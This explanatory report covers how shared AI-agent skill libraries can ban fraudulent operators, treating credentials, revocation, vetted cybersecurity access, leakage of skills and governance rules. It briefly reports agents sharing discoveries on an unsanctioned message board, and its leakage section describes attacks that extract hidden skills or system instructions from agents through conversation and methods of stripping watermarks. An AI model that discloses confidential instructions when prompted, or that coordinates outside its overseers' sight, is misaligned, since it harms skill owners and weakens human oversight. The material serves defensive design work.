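The library can verify the signature and ban the pseudonym. The intermediary knows that the operator has a pseudonym but not which one, and will refuse to sign another. Friedman and Resnick point out that someone who watches the requests could link a person to a pseudonym that appears immediately afterwards. Waiting a random length of time before using the pseudonym makes this link harder to draw.

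This answers much of the privacy objection, but the managers still have to decide how widely each pseudonym applies. If operators use a different pseudonym at each library, nobody can link their activities across libraries, but a fraudster banned by one library can start afresh at the next. A single pseudonym for all libraries would allow one ban to exclude the fraudster everywhere, though the libraries could then pool what they know about every honest user. A sensible compromise might be a shared pseudonym for the few dangerous tools and separate ones for everything else. Victims seeking compensation would still need a real name. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold these names and disclose them when necessary, much as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

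### Internet standards in late 2026

Pseudonyms and agent IDs are much more useful if many services recognise the same kind. Most of the work towards this is at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. That work was still at an early stage in late 2026.

The IETF's Web Bot Auth group is developing a way for automated programs to prove cryptographically who they are when they visit websites (Flanagan, 2026, *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*). Another IETF group maintains OAuth, which lets people give an application access to an account without handing over a password. That group spent the autumn reconsidering whether OAuth's old assumptions suit software that acts with little supervision. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) stresses that the proposals were at different stages and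 that discussing them did not make them standards.

There were many proposals for identifying agents. In *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, Flanagan (2026) found two unrelated ones that were both named AAuth. One had become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, and the other would extend OAuth. An IETF group that deals with the identity of running software was also designing what it called the AI Identity Management System.

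Participants at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco discussed whether an identifier should refer to a piece of software or to one running instance of it, and how much a service needs to know about a sub-agent. Banning an agent that can be copied or forked raises similar questions.

The proposal most relevant to holding operators responsible is *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), which argues that when an action involves several services, existing logs can't reliably show who started it, under whose authority, and how the permissions changed along the way. The IETF declined Kühlewind's request for a session in July. Kuehlewind and Birkholz published a revised draft, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), in September, and the San Francisco meeting included a session on AUDIT.

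Standards like these could make it much easier to trace a fraud to an account. They would do less to stop the account's owner from opening another, because proving that a request comes from a particular key doesn't limit how many keys one person can have. For now, a library that wants its bans to last has to make new identities harder to get itself, through fees, deposits, waiting periods or its own checks on applicants.

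## Credentials, access checks and revocation

A ban has no effect until the library's tools refuse requests from the banned operator's agents, so each tool must check who is calling and what the caller may do. The managers also need a way to cancel permissions they have already granted, which is harder.

### One request to a hosted tool

Suppose a programmer's agent wants to run the library's flaw-finding tool on a program that the programmer maintains.

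1. The managers confirm who the programmer is and that the programmer controls the program. They then issue a credential, a signed statement containing the agent's public key, the permission (to search this one program) and an expiry time.
2. The agent sends the tool a request together with the credential.
3. The tool verifies the managers' signature and the expiry time. Forged, altered and expired credentials fail here.
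4. The tool sends the agent a random string, and the agent signs it with its private key. A thief who has copied the credential but not the key fails here.
5. The tool compares the request with the permission. A request to search somebody else's program fails here.
6. The tool checks whether the managers have cancelled the credential since they issued it.
7. The tool runs the search or refuses, and records the decision.

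The random string in step 4 comes from *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026). Without this step, anyone who holds a credential can use it.

Steps 3 and 4 are authentication, which establishes who is asking, and steps 5 and 6 are authorisation, which establishes what that party may do. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes the Agent Identity Protocol for agents that call tools and pass work to one another. The protocol returns one error code when authentication fails because a token is missing, forged or expired, and another when authorisation fails because a valid token doesn't cover the request. An honest operator can then tell whether to renew the credential or ask for a wider permission.

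Proof of an operator's identity doesn't show that the operator has behaved well. Good standing needs a separate statement, for example that the managers have no current ban against the operator. The two statements need different lifetimes, because an operator's identity may stay the same for years while its standing can change in a minute. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) favours a stable identity record combined with short-lived, narrow permissions. It also gives each agent one of four states (registered, active, suspended or retired), so that suspending an agent doesn't erase its history. The managers can then restore a hijacked agent once it has been repaired, and they still have the evidence if the operator disputes the suspension.

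The same work lists many reasons to revoke an agent's permission, including a finished task, a new model, a poisoned memory and an unusual pattern of calls. Most of these are not misconduct, so if other libraries treated every revocation as evidence of it, they would penalise operators for routine maintenance.

Checking credentials takes very little time. Prakash measured 0.049 milliseconds to verify a simple token with the faster of two implementations. In a test where one agent passed work to another, the whole protocol took 2.35 of 2,749 milliseconds, and the language model took nearly all the rest. Even so, many tools have had no checks, and a tool that doesn't authenticate its callers can't exclude a particular one. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic of about 2,000 servers using the Model Context Protocol, none of which required authentication. The protocol has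 since added an optional authorisation layer.

### Passing permissions to sub-agents

Agents often delegate part of their own permission to other agents. In Subramanian and Sengupta's example, a traveller gives a coordinating agent 5,000 dollars to plan a trip from Los Angeles to Paris. The coordinator lets a flight agent hold seats worth up to 1,500 dollars and gives separate permissions to agents that handle hotels and restaurants. Each new credential is tied to the one before it, so an airline can check that every step narrowed the permission. If the traveller cancels the coordinator's permission, an airline that follows the chain will find the cancellation and refuse the flight agent too. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies the narrowing rule to time, so a delegated permission may expire earlier than the permission it came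 from but never later.

The Agent Identity Protocol enforces this narrowing by having each agent add a signed block to the token. In Prakash's tests, all 100 attempts to widen a permission failed. However, the budget in a token is a ceiling for that token, not a running balance, so sub-agents can jointly overspend, like the successor agents in Zhu and Wang's example. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests reserving part of the overall limit for an agent before it acts, so that no other agent can use that part.

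#### When a sub-agent has several parents

Suppose two companies, Acorn and Birch, each authorise the same translation agent to use the library, and the agent passes part of its permission to a spelling agent. If Acorn withdraws its authorisation, a simple system might cancel the translation agent's access and any permission it passed on, and Birch would lose a service it still authorises. Conversely, if only Acorn had authorised the translation agent, but the spelling agent ran on another company's systems, a cancellation limited to Acorn's own records would miss the spelling agent.

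Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define which agents should lose access. They treat the agents as points in a network *G*, with an arrow for each delegated permission. An agent is authorised if at least one unbroken path leads to it from a trusted source. When somebody cancels the link *e*, the agents that should lose access are

reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

where reach(*G*) is the set of agents that such paths lead to, and the backslash means "without". In other words, an agent loses access only if every path to it used the cancelled link. The translation agent keeps its access because the path through Birch survives.

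The system needs to evaluate simultaneous withdrawals together. If Acorn and Birch both withdraw and the system handles each withdrawal separately, it finds another valid path each time and cancels nothing. In tests on randomly generated networks, handling withdrawals separately left at least one agent with access it should have lost in about 21% of cases.

Liu and colleagues also recorded 500 runs of workflows built with LangGraph, a toolkit for connecting agents. The runs covered 25 combinations of workflow and input, 13 of which included an agent with more than one parent. They then simulated cancelling individual links. In 320 cases where a shared agent still had another valid parent, VERA always preserved the agent, while cancelling everything below the link always removed it. Cancelling only within one company's records missed agents in all 880 cases where the effects crossed a company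 boundary.

In a network of 2,000 agents, VERA took about 2 milliseconds to find the affected agents and under half a second to check the signed proof. A tool does this work once per revocation rather than on every call. The workflows were controlled examples, so the results don't show how often real agents share parents.

VERA's rule can prevent some false exclusions. If the managers ban Acorn for fraud, Birch keeps its translation service. But the translation agent might still work for Acorn, using the access it has through Birch. To prevent that, the permission would have to cover only Birch's jobs, and Liu and colleagues note that permissions tied to a particular path need a different rule. If the translation agent itself is the defector, the managers have to cancel every link to it.

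### Three ways to revoke

When a tool keeps its own list of permitted agents, its owner can revoke an agent's access by deleting the agent's name. Revocation is harder when many tools accept the same credential. Subramanian and Sengupta point out that if a tool can check a credential without contacting anyone, revoking that credential is extremely difficult or impossible. Contacting another party to check the credential delays the request.

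Three compromises are common. With short-lived tokens, the managers exclude an agent by not renewing its token. With a status list, they publish the serial numbers of cancelled credentials, and each tool downloads the list periodically. With a live check, the tool queries the managers' server on every call. The table compares them for 1,000 agents that each make 20 calls a minute around the clock.

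| | One-hour tokens | Status list, downloaded every ten minutes | Live check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest delay | One hour | Ten minutes | Almost none |
| Most calls per agent after the decision | 1,200 | 200 | Only those already under way |
| Load on the managers' server per day | 24,000 renewals | 144 downloads for each tool | 28.8 million checks |
| What the managers learn | When each agent is active | Nothing about individual calls | The time and tool of every call |
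| If the managers' server fails | Agents lose access as their tokens expire | Tools use an old list or stop | Tools refuse everyone or admit everyone |

The figure of 1,200 calls is 60 minutes multiplied by 20 calls a minute, and assumes that the managers decide just after the agent has renewed its token. If the decision comes at a random moment, the average is 600. Any delay in passing on the decision adds to the total. Liu and colleagues suggest budgeting for

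*v*(*T* + *δ*)

calls, where *v* is the rate of calls, *T* the token's lifetime and *δ* the delay in delivering the revocation. If the decision takes two minutes to reach the server that renews tokens, the maximum rises to 1,240.

A defector who expects to be caught can also raise *v*. At 200 calls a minute, a one-hour token would permit 12,000 calls. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) therefore proposes limiting tokens by number of calls as well as by time. It treats revocation like the problem of keeping copies of data consistent across a computer's processors. A token that expires after an hour or 50 calls, whichever comes first, permits at most 50 calls after the decision to revoke it, however fast the agent makes them. But an honest agent making 20 calls a minute would have to renew it every two and a half minutes.

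The delay matters more the faster an agent can do harm. In the earlier example, each defector caused 60 more units of harm per period with the flaw-finding tool than without it. If a period is a month and the harm accrues evenly, an extra hour of access adds less than 0.1 units. But an attacker may need only a few calls to find a flaw that lets it into a bank's server, in which case an hour is far too long.

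The managers also have to decide what a tool should do when it can't reach them. If it admits everyone, a banned operator can regain access by cutting the tool's connection, but if it refuses everyone, one broken server locks out all the honest users. The flaw-finding tool should refuse, because a few hours without it will do most maintainers little harm. A translation tool could reasonably keep checking users against an old list.

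It is probably best to use live checks for the few dangerous tools and one-hour tokens for the rest. If the managers host the dangerous tools themselves, they already see every call, so live checks reduce privacy only slightly.

### Gaps in current proposals

#### Tokens that the operator signs

The first version of the Agent Identity Protocol relies on tokens that last less than an hour and has no working revocation system. An identity document may point to a list of revoked keys, but neither of Prakash's two implementations checks it.

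The more serious problem for a library trying to exclude defectors is that operators sign their own agents' tokens. In this protocol, the person or system that starts a job signs the first block, which establishes what the operator allows its agent to do. Short lifetimes therefore protect an operator if its token is stolen, but they don't protect the library from the operator, who can sign a new token every hour. To exclude that operator, the tool needs its own list of banned identities or a second credential that only the library's managers can issue. The list wouldn't help if an identity were only a key that the operator could replace.

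The protocol also cannot prevent an agent from misusing a valid permission, as Prakash acknowledges. An agent with permission to translate letters could still translate fraudulent ones. The protocol rejected all 600 simulated attacks in Prakash's tests, but these were attempts to break the token rules, such as using an expired token.

#### Revocations that arrive but don't take effect

Large systems often put gateways between agents and tools. A gateway is a server that decides which calls to let through, and it may store permissions to save time. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, break a revocation into six stages:

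1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The issuer's system queues a message about it.
3. A receiving server acknowledges the message.
4. The receiving server checks and stores it.
5. Every gateway blocks the permission and confirms that it has done so.
6. No forbidden action takes effect during a set observation period.

Their main experiment used eight gateways and two receiving servers, each responsible for four of them. Both servers acknowledged and stored the revocation, but the researchers blocked one of them from passing it on. Of 225 calls made after the revocation, 112 went through and changed files or database records. The same thing happened in all 30 rounds, and again in a second set of 30 on separate machines. When the researchers removed the block, the gateways refused every call.

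The proportion, just under half, results from the experiment's design and can't be used to estimate how often such faults occur. The experiment shows that the issuer's records can look complete while half of the gateways still admit the banned agent.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test with a live agent working on file and database tasks. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 further calls, all of which failed. When it didn't, the agent made 344 further calls, all of which succeeded, and 145 of them changed something. The agent used an old model, GPT-4.1 mini, and completed only 4 of its 60 task runs, so a more capable agent might do more with the same access.

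Confirmation from the gateways doesn't prove that a revocation is complete either. In eight test scenarios, only one revocation was actually complete, but six counted as complete under a rule that accepted the gateways' confirmations, and all eight did under a rule that accepted storage by the receiving server. The managers should therefore also test a revocation, for instance by checking that the banned agent's next calls fail. An expiry time is a useful fallback, because a gateway that never receives the revocation will still stop accepting the token when it expires.

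#### Shared memory

Cancelling a credential does much less to protect a shared memory. Suppose an agent plants false bank details for a supplier, and the managers ban the agent a week later. The ban stops it from reading or writing anything new, but other agents may already have copied the details into their own notes or built them into a skill for paying invoices.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that retain information between tasks. Only 72 dealt with what authorises a stored item to influence an action, and only 27 offered any way to return to an earlier state. The survey concludes that researchers have largely neglected the cancellation of partial delegations and its knock-on effects. VERA now addresses part of this for live permissions, but not for memories.

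Ding and colleagues describe deletion as a cascade that has to reach logs, summaries, search indexes, saved prompts, shared memories and skills. One method they review withdraws everything derived from a bad entry, then restores only the parts that pass a check. The method depends on a record of which entries came from which, and agents often destroy that record when they condense several notes into one. Removing a defector's influence from a pool therefore requires tracking the origin of its entries from the beginning.

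### Vetted access to cybersecurity models

AI companies already restrict some dangerous capabilities the way a library might restrict its flaw-finding tool. Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that give approved users fewer refusals on cybersecurity work. The models run on servers that the companies or their cloud partners control, so a banned user has no copy to keep using.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) had three tiers in early December 2026.

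| Tier | Work it permits | Who may apply | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to incidents and confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and writing attacks | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised high-risk tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

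Individuals show government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants for Red Team Access must also provide evidence such as a professional accreditation. A small testing firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and document recent work. These conditions make a new identity slow and expensive to obtain. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

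Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. If an organisation using its developer console exceeds the user limit for its tier, all the organisation's workspaces automatically lose the special access until the number of users is back within the limit. Rejected applicants can keep using the general models and may reapply after seven days.

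Until 15 December 2026, Defense Access allows access keys that last up to seven days, long enough for 201,600 calls at 20 calls a minute. But Anthropic can check an account's status on each request, so it can probably end access long before the key expires. The seven-day limit mainly restricts how long a thief could use a stolen key unnoticed. After 15 December, Defense Access no longer permits these keys. Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* describes this system as issuing short-lived, limited credentials at the time of each request.

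The programme also refuses some applicants who have done nothing wrong. In October 2026, Anthropic listed reasons for refusal that included an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could force it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Because these criteria don't depend on conduct, they can limit the spread of a dangerous tool but can't deter misconduct.

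OpenAI's programme has two tiers, described in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models with adjusted safeguards, and Daybreak Red adds models trained specially for cybersecurity. According to *Trusted Access for Cyber*, the factors OpenAI considers include the applicant's identity, risk, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The terms for business customers forbid them to share their credentials or to sell access without permission, and let OpenAI suspend or end access without a refund. OpenAI does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

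The newest model in the programme is GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced on 5 November 2026 for a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the model's users must meet extra identity and account security requirements. The model also checks in with OpenAI more often when a user requests a high-risk action. This resembles a live check, but it examines the request as well as the user's standing.

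Separate tiers also let a company withdraw a model from most users without cutting everyone off. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 model from the public and halted the rollout of Mythos 5. According to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*, some members of Project Glasswing, a closed cybersecurity programme with about 200 organisations, could still use an earlier preview of Mythos.

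Honest users give up some privacy under both programmes. Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain their data to watch for misuse. In late October, OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had chosen not to share it. Some users feared that OpenAI would use their work to train models that competed with their businesses. OpenAI later told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and it would use the data only to prevent abuse.

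## Copying and leakage

The fifth premise of the case for exclusion is that defectors can't get the same improvement, or a good substitute, some other way. This premise is hard to satisfy when the improvement is knowledge. Anyone who has read a set of instructions can keep them and pass on copies, and someone who has never seen them can sometimes work them out from the results. Even if the library's managers ban the right fraudster and refuse every new credential, the fraudster may still have last month's skills on a laptop.

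### Four routes

Leakage is the escape of a shared improvement to agents that were meant to be kept out. It can happen in four ways:

- A former member keeps using a copy from before the ban.
- A current member passes the skill on, as a favour, for money or by publishing it. One such member is enough to supply everyone the managers have excluded.
- An outsider infers the skill from what an agent visibly does with it.
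- Someone rediscovers it independently, without any contact with the library.

Copying is already common in open registries. *SkillCODER* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 47,094 ClawHub skills, nearly 7,000 of which were exact copies republished by other authors. Anyone could download the originals, so the figure is better evidence of how easy copying is than of how often members of a closed pool would leak its skills.

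### Recovering hidden skills

A provider can avoid handing out copies of a skill by keeping it on its own server and letting users talk to an agent that has read it. Several studies in 2026 tested how well this hides the skill from users.

In *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to get agents to disclose a skill through conversation alone. They wrote 120 requests of 12 kinds and tried each up to three times on agents running five commercial models. The simplest kind of request produced the skill's complete text in 48% of cases on average, from 0% with DeepSeek-V3.2 to 90% with GPT-5. The most effective kind averaged 72%. Counting only exact copies understates the leak, because DeepSeek's replies still revealed about 69% of the content, according to a model that judged them. Wang and colleagues also recovered the skill through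 the ordinary websites of ChatGPT and Claude.

The main target was a popular skill that anyone could already read, and in these first tests the agents had no instructions to keep it secret. A confidential skill might be harder to copy. A simple instruction not to reveal the skill cut exact recovery from 48% to 18%, and a more elaborate one cut it to zero, although replies still revealed much of the skill's meaning. A filter on the agent's replies stopped every exact copy but let through almost all replies that conveyed the skill's meaning in a different form.

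Each attempt takes little effort, and an attacker needs only one to succeed. If a defence blocks 99% of attempts and each is independent of the others, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed. A provider that watches for repeated attempts could ban the account well before the hundredth, but the ban helps only if opening a new account takes more effort than making another attempt.

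#### Watching instead of asking

Geng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Matter*, tried to copy a hidden skill without asking for it. They gave agents ordinary tasks, compared the visible steps taken with and without the skill, and had a language model write a substitute based on the differences. Then they measured how well agents performed with the substitute. The table gives average success rates across six combinations of model and scaffold. Its last column gives the rates for a skill that the same language model wrote from a short description of the task, without observing the agent.

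| Tasks | No skill | Original skill | Skill inferred from behaviour | Skill written from a description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 71.50% | 86.84% | 84.59% | 78.56% |
| Office documents | 62.82% | 71.93% | 69.30% | 66.96% |
| Web search | 43.39% | 53.15% | 50.85% | 46.29% |
| Mathematics | 29.31% | 36.47% | 35.06% | 31.23% |
| Simulated household | 91.87% | 95.48% | 93.49% | 92.10% |

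The original skills added 9.0 points on average, and the inferred ones added 6.88, about three quarters as much. Yet in a comparison using one of the models, the inferred skills contained only about a fifth of the originals' specific rules. Much of a skill's benefit may come from a few of its rules, or from sound general advice that many skills would contain.

The last column supports the second explanation and is also the best evidence here on rediscovery. A skill written from only a description of the task gained 3.25 points, more than a third of the original benefit. In the SkillsBench tests, agents that wrote their own skills did worse than agents with none, but they had to write the skill and solve the task in one job, whereas Geng and colleagues had a separate model write the skill beforehand. An excluded operator could easily use a separate model in the same way.

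Geng and colleagues had also given every agent the more elaborate secrecy instruction from the earlier study. With this instruction, asking for the skill recovered nothing useful, but it could still be recovered by watching the agent. They ran these tests in their own controlled environments rather than on live commercial services, where a provider might show users fewer of the agent's steps.

Providers have good reasons to show an agent's steps, since users need them to catch mistakes and managers need them to investigate misconduct. *RedAct* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026) measured how much other agents can learn from published records of an agent's work. On 75 specialised tasks, agents that learned from the raw records gained between 44.7% and 67.1% of the benefit of having the skill itself, depending on how they used the records.

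### Four defences

#### Keeping the improvement on a server

Hosting prevents members from keeping or resharing a file, but people can still learn how a tool works by questioning it or watching it run. Hosting probably protects a narrow tool better than a conversational agent. For example, a hosted version of the Slack skill that returns only a list of tasks gives an attacker no agent to question and few steps to observe.

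Huang and colleagues argue that a hosted skill is a different product from a delivered one. Companies often want the skill's text so that they can check its security, adapt it and run it on their own machines. After ClawHavoc, wanting to read a skill before trusting it is reasonable.

#### Releasing it in parts

A provider can publish the general procedure and hold back the few details that make it work especially well. Xu and colleagues built a system that does this for records of an agent's work. A language model lists the formulas, thresholds, tool choices and checks that the owner wants to protect, and a person removes duplicates. Another model call then rewrites in general terms any steps that reveal these details, while keeping the final results, the evidence of which tools the agent used and the order of events.

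Agents that learned from these edited records made no more progress on the tasks than agents without the skill, though under one method of reuse they finished slightly more tasks (46.1% compared with 45.2%). Editing the records depends on the owner recognising which details matter. It also can't protect details that members need for their work, and members who each hold a different part can combine them.

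#### Marking each copy

When members must have a skill's text, the provider can give each member a slightly different version and use the differences to trace a leak. SkillCODER, a system by Huang and colleagues, spreads extra instructions through the skill. These instructions are designed to do nothing until the agent receives a query that only the owner knows how to write. The agent then produces a short block of text whose format shows that the skill came from that owner.

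Word choices inside the block identify the buyer. At one position, for example, one buyer's copy has the agent write "ledger" and another's has it write "registry". There are 32 such positions, and the patterns assigned to any two buyers differ in at least 16 of them, so the owner can usually identify the buyer even if some words are wrong or missing. The system accepts the closest match if

2*e* + *s* < 16

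where *e* is the number of wrong words and *s* the number of missing ones. It would accept a match with five of each, but not one with six wrong and five missing.

Huang and colleagues made 16 marked copies of each of six skills. They tested the marks with six models and three scaffolds, then tried to remove the marks.

| What the leaker does | Owner's skill recognised | Right buyer is the closest match |
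|---|---|---|
| Uses the copy unchanged | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| Has another model rewrite it | 96.1% | 83.7% |
| Removes likely marks, knowing how the system works | 87.9% | 76.4% |
| Deletes every difference between two buyers' copies | 92.7% | 64.5% |
| Deletes every difference between three buyers' copies | 86.4% | 62.9% |

The last three rows, which come from a single model and scaffold, suggest that a trace is good evidence against a careless leaker but much weaker evidence when several buyers cooperate. In the last row, the closest match was the wrong buyer more than a third of the time, though the acceptance rule might have rejected some of those matches. Even a correct match shows only whose copy leaked, and a thief may have stolen that copy from an honest member. Managers should therefore investigate a match before banning anyone.

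A marked copy still works after it leaks. To test for the marks, the owner must be able to query an agent that uses the copy, so a fraudster who runs it privately will never be tested. The marks also affect honest buyers, because they lowered the judged quality of agents' work by an average of 9.8 points out of 100 on the four open models and about 13 on the two commercial ones.

#### Licence terms

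A licence can forbid resharing and require a banned operator to delete every copy. An established company has reason to comply because the owner can sue, and a marked copy can serve as evidence. But the owner can't check whether an operator has deleted its copies, and someone already committing fraud is unlikely to worry about breach of contract. Copyright generally protects the wording of instructions rather than the method they describe, so it may not cover a skill rewritten in different words.

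None of these defences prevents rediscovery. If others can easily work out an improvement for themselves, withholding it buys at most some time.

### Why updates are easier to withhold

Delaying access can still help a lot if the improvement keeps changing. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, notes that skill libraries go stale as tasks, tools, models and safety requirements change. If the message service in the Slack example moves to another port, members get a corrected skill the next day, while a banned operator's copy still sends the agent to the old port.

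Suppose a copy keeps a fraction *k* of its value from one period to the next. In the running example, access is worth *v* = 10 units per period, so *t* periods after the ban the old copy is worth *vk*ᵗ and the operator is worse off by *v*(1 − *k*ᵗ). If the copy loses a tenth of its value each period, the operator loses 1 unit in the first period, 1.9 in the second and 2.7 in the third. Adding up all future periods, and valuing each at *d* = 0.9 times the one before, gives

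*dv* / (1 − *d*) − *dkv* / (1 − *dk*)

The first term, 90 units, is the full value of future access. The second, 8.1/0.19 or about 43 units, is what the kept copy is still worth. The loss from exclusion is therefore about 47 units instead of 90. If the managers detect 60% of defections, the threat of a ban outweighs gains of up to 28 units instead of 54.

| Value the copy loses each period | Loss from exclusion | Largest gain the threat outweighs |
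|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 8 | 5 |
| 5% | 31 | 19 |
| 10% | 47 | 28 |
| 20% | 64 | 39 |
| 50% | 82 | 49 |
| All of it at once | 90 | 54 |

A finished item, such as a translation skill, belongs near the top of the table. The correct Portuguese terms for invoices hardly change from year to year, so a fraudster who has already downloaded the skill loses almost nothing when banned. A list of newly found software flaws belongs near the bottom because a copy soon goes out of date.

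The ageing of a copy does little to deter impatient operators, because most of the loss comes later. With *d* = 0.5, an operator without a copy loses 10 units from a ban, while one whose copy declines in value by a tenth each period loses only 1.8. An operator who plans to disappear soon can be well served by an old copy.

A stream also loses much of its advantage if a current member keeps leaking the updates. If each update reaches the banned operator one period late, the operator always has a copy worth 9 units and loses only 1 unit per period, or 9 in total. But the leaker risks being caught with every update, whereas a finished item has to be leaked only once. If the managers have a 20% chance of tracing each leaked update, the leaker has about an 11% chance of leaking ten without being traced.

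### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft has run a pool of this kind, the Microsoft Active Protections Program, since 2008. It gives security companies details of flaws in Microsoft's products shortly before the monthly release of fixes, so that they can have protections ready for their customers. The program exists partly because of leakage by inference. *Microsoft Drops Chinese Firm From Vulnerability-Sharing Group* (Burt, 2012) quotes a Microsoft manager explaining that attackers were studying each published fix to work out the flaw it repaired, and that defenders had to race them.

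In March 2012, Microsoft fixed a critical flaw in the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely. Two days later, it learned that code demonstrating the flaw was public. Microsoft acknowledged in *Proof of concept code available for MS12-020* (2012) that details of the code appeared to match what it had shared with its partners.

Luigi Auriemma, the researcher who had found the flaw, recognised a piece of data in the code because he had modified it by hand. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft partnership gives the boot to Chinese security firm* quotes him as having "no doubts" that the leak came from Microsoft, probably through its partners. His edit had accidentally marked the data, which pointed to the chain of distribution, but it couldn't show which partner was responsible, presumably because they had all received the same data. Microsoft's investigation identified a Chinese company,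 Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, and in May Microsoft removed it for breaking its non-disclosure agreement.

The 2025 case is much less clear. Hackers broke into more than 400 government agencies and companies through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft blamed groups backed by the Chinese state. A policy brief from FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, says that Microsoft had told programme members about the flaws three times between 24 June and 7 July. Microsoft investigated whether a member had leaked them, but a spokesman would say only that there were "multiple working theories on the cause", according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025).

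Microsoft nevertheless restricted members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, such as China, where a 2021 law sets a 48-hour deadline. These members stopped receiving demonstration code and instead got a general written description when the fixes came out. Under the programme's current rules, Microsoft gives them general information six hours before the fixes. Other members get 24 hours' notice, and experienced members that share threat data get five days.

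The programme is a good fit for the argument about ageing in one respect. An expelled security company keeps every warning it has received, but most of those warnings lose their commercial value once the fixes are public. By being expelled, the company therefore loses nearly the full value of future warnings, as in the bottom row of the table.

For an attacker, though, a warning is most valuable before the fix appears, and a single leak then can do enormous damage that expelling the leaker won't undo. Microsoft therefore gives the riskiest members less detail and shorter notice. Even short notice may now be too long, since Microsoft's *Vulnerability shielding*, published in November 2026, warns that an attacker can turn a flaw into a working attack within hours. It adds that 38% of critical flaws in the monthly releases remain unrepaired on customers' systems for more than five days. A leaked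 warning can therefore stay useful to criminals for some time after it has lost its value to a security company.

The expulsion in 2012 also may not have deterred others. In 2021, after a global attack on Microsoft's Exchange email servers, the company's inquiry focused on at least two other Chinese members as possible sources of a leak, TechCentral reported. If those suspicions were right, the threat of expulsion may have failed because the companies weren't free to respond to it. A company that has to choose between losing early warnings and disobeying its government will probably give up the warnings.

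### Rival pools

Excluded operators can pool what they have and maintain it together, without relying on leaks from the old library. Sharing repairs would make their copies age more slowly. If the aging rate fell from 10% to 5% per period, each operator would lose 31 units from exclusion instead of 47.

Such a pool would learn from far fewer agents than the main library, and its members would have good reason to distrust one another's uploads. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, shared memory became less useful when contributions were unreliable or nobody edited them, so a pool of fraudsters would need reviewers and probably bans of its own. The pool could still do a lot of harm if it specialised in the few things fraudsters need most. Agents may even start one without their operators' approval. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra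 and Greenblatt, 2026), an investigation for the AI evaluator METR, found that OpenAI agents had shared discoveries on an unsanctioned message board.

Careless bans would make a rival pool stronger. The detector in the running example flags about 48 honest agents along with 30 defectors. If the managers exclude them all from the whole library, most of the people looking for an alternative will be honest operators who can write good skills and fix broken ones, and the defectors would benefit from that work. If the managers withhold only the few dangerous tools, the honest operators can stay in the main library and have much less reason to build another.

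## Rules, sanctions and appeals

Honest operators who think a library's bans are unfair have good reason to leave for a rival pool. To keep them, the managers need rules that members accept, penalties that fit the offence and a way to correct mistakes. Villagers who share forests, fisheries and irrigation canals have needed the same things for centuries, and some have achieved them without an outside authority.

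### Ostrom's design principles

Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues collected studies of shared resources, some of which had lasted for centuries while others had collapsed. In her chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), Ostrom recalls spending weeks looking for specific rules that the successful communities shared, and finding none. She then looked for more general patterns, and in 1990 published eight, which she called design principles.

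Twenty years later, *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) compared the principles with 77 cases. A case supports a principle if the community followed it and succeeded, or didn't follow it and failed.

| Principle | What it requires | Supporting cases per opposing case |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | People know who may use the resource and where it ends | 5.3 for users, 2.2 for the resource |
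| Fit | Rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more contribute more | 5.0 for conditions, 10.0 for contributions |
| Participation | Most people affected by the rules can help change them | 2.8 |
| Monitoring | Someone checks what users do, and answers to them | 3.8 for having monitors, 11.7 for accountable ones |
| Graduated sanctions | Penalties depend on how serious the offence is and how often it happens | 2.3 |
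| Dispute resolution | Users can settle conflicts quickly, cheaply and locally | 3.2 |
| Right to organise | Governments don't challenge the users' right to make rules | 2.2 |
| Nesting | Small groups belong to larger ones that handle wider problems | 2.0 |

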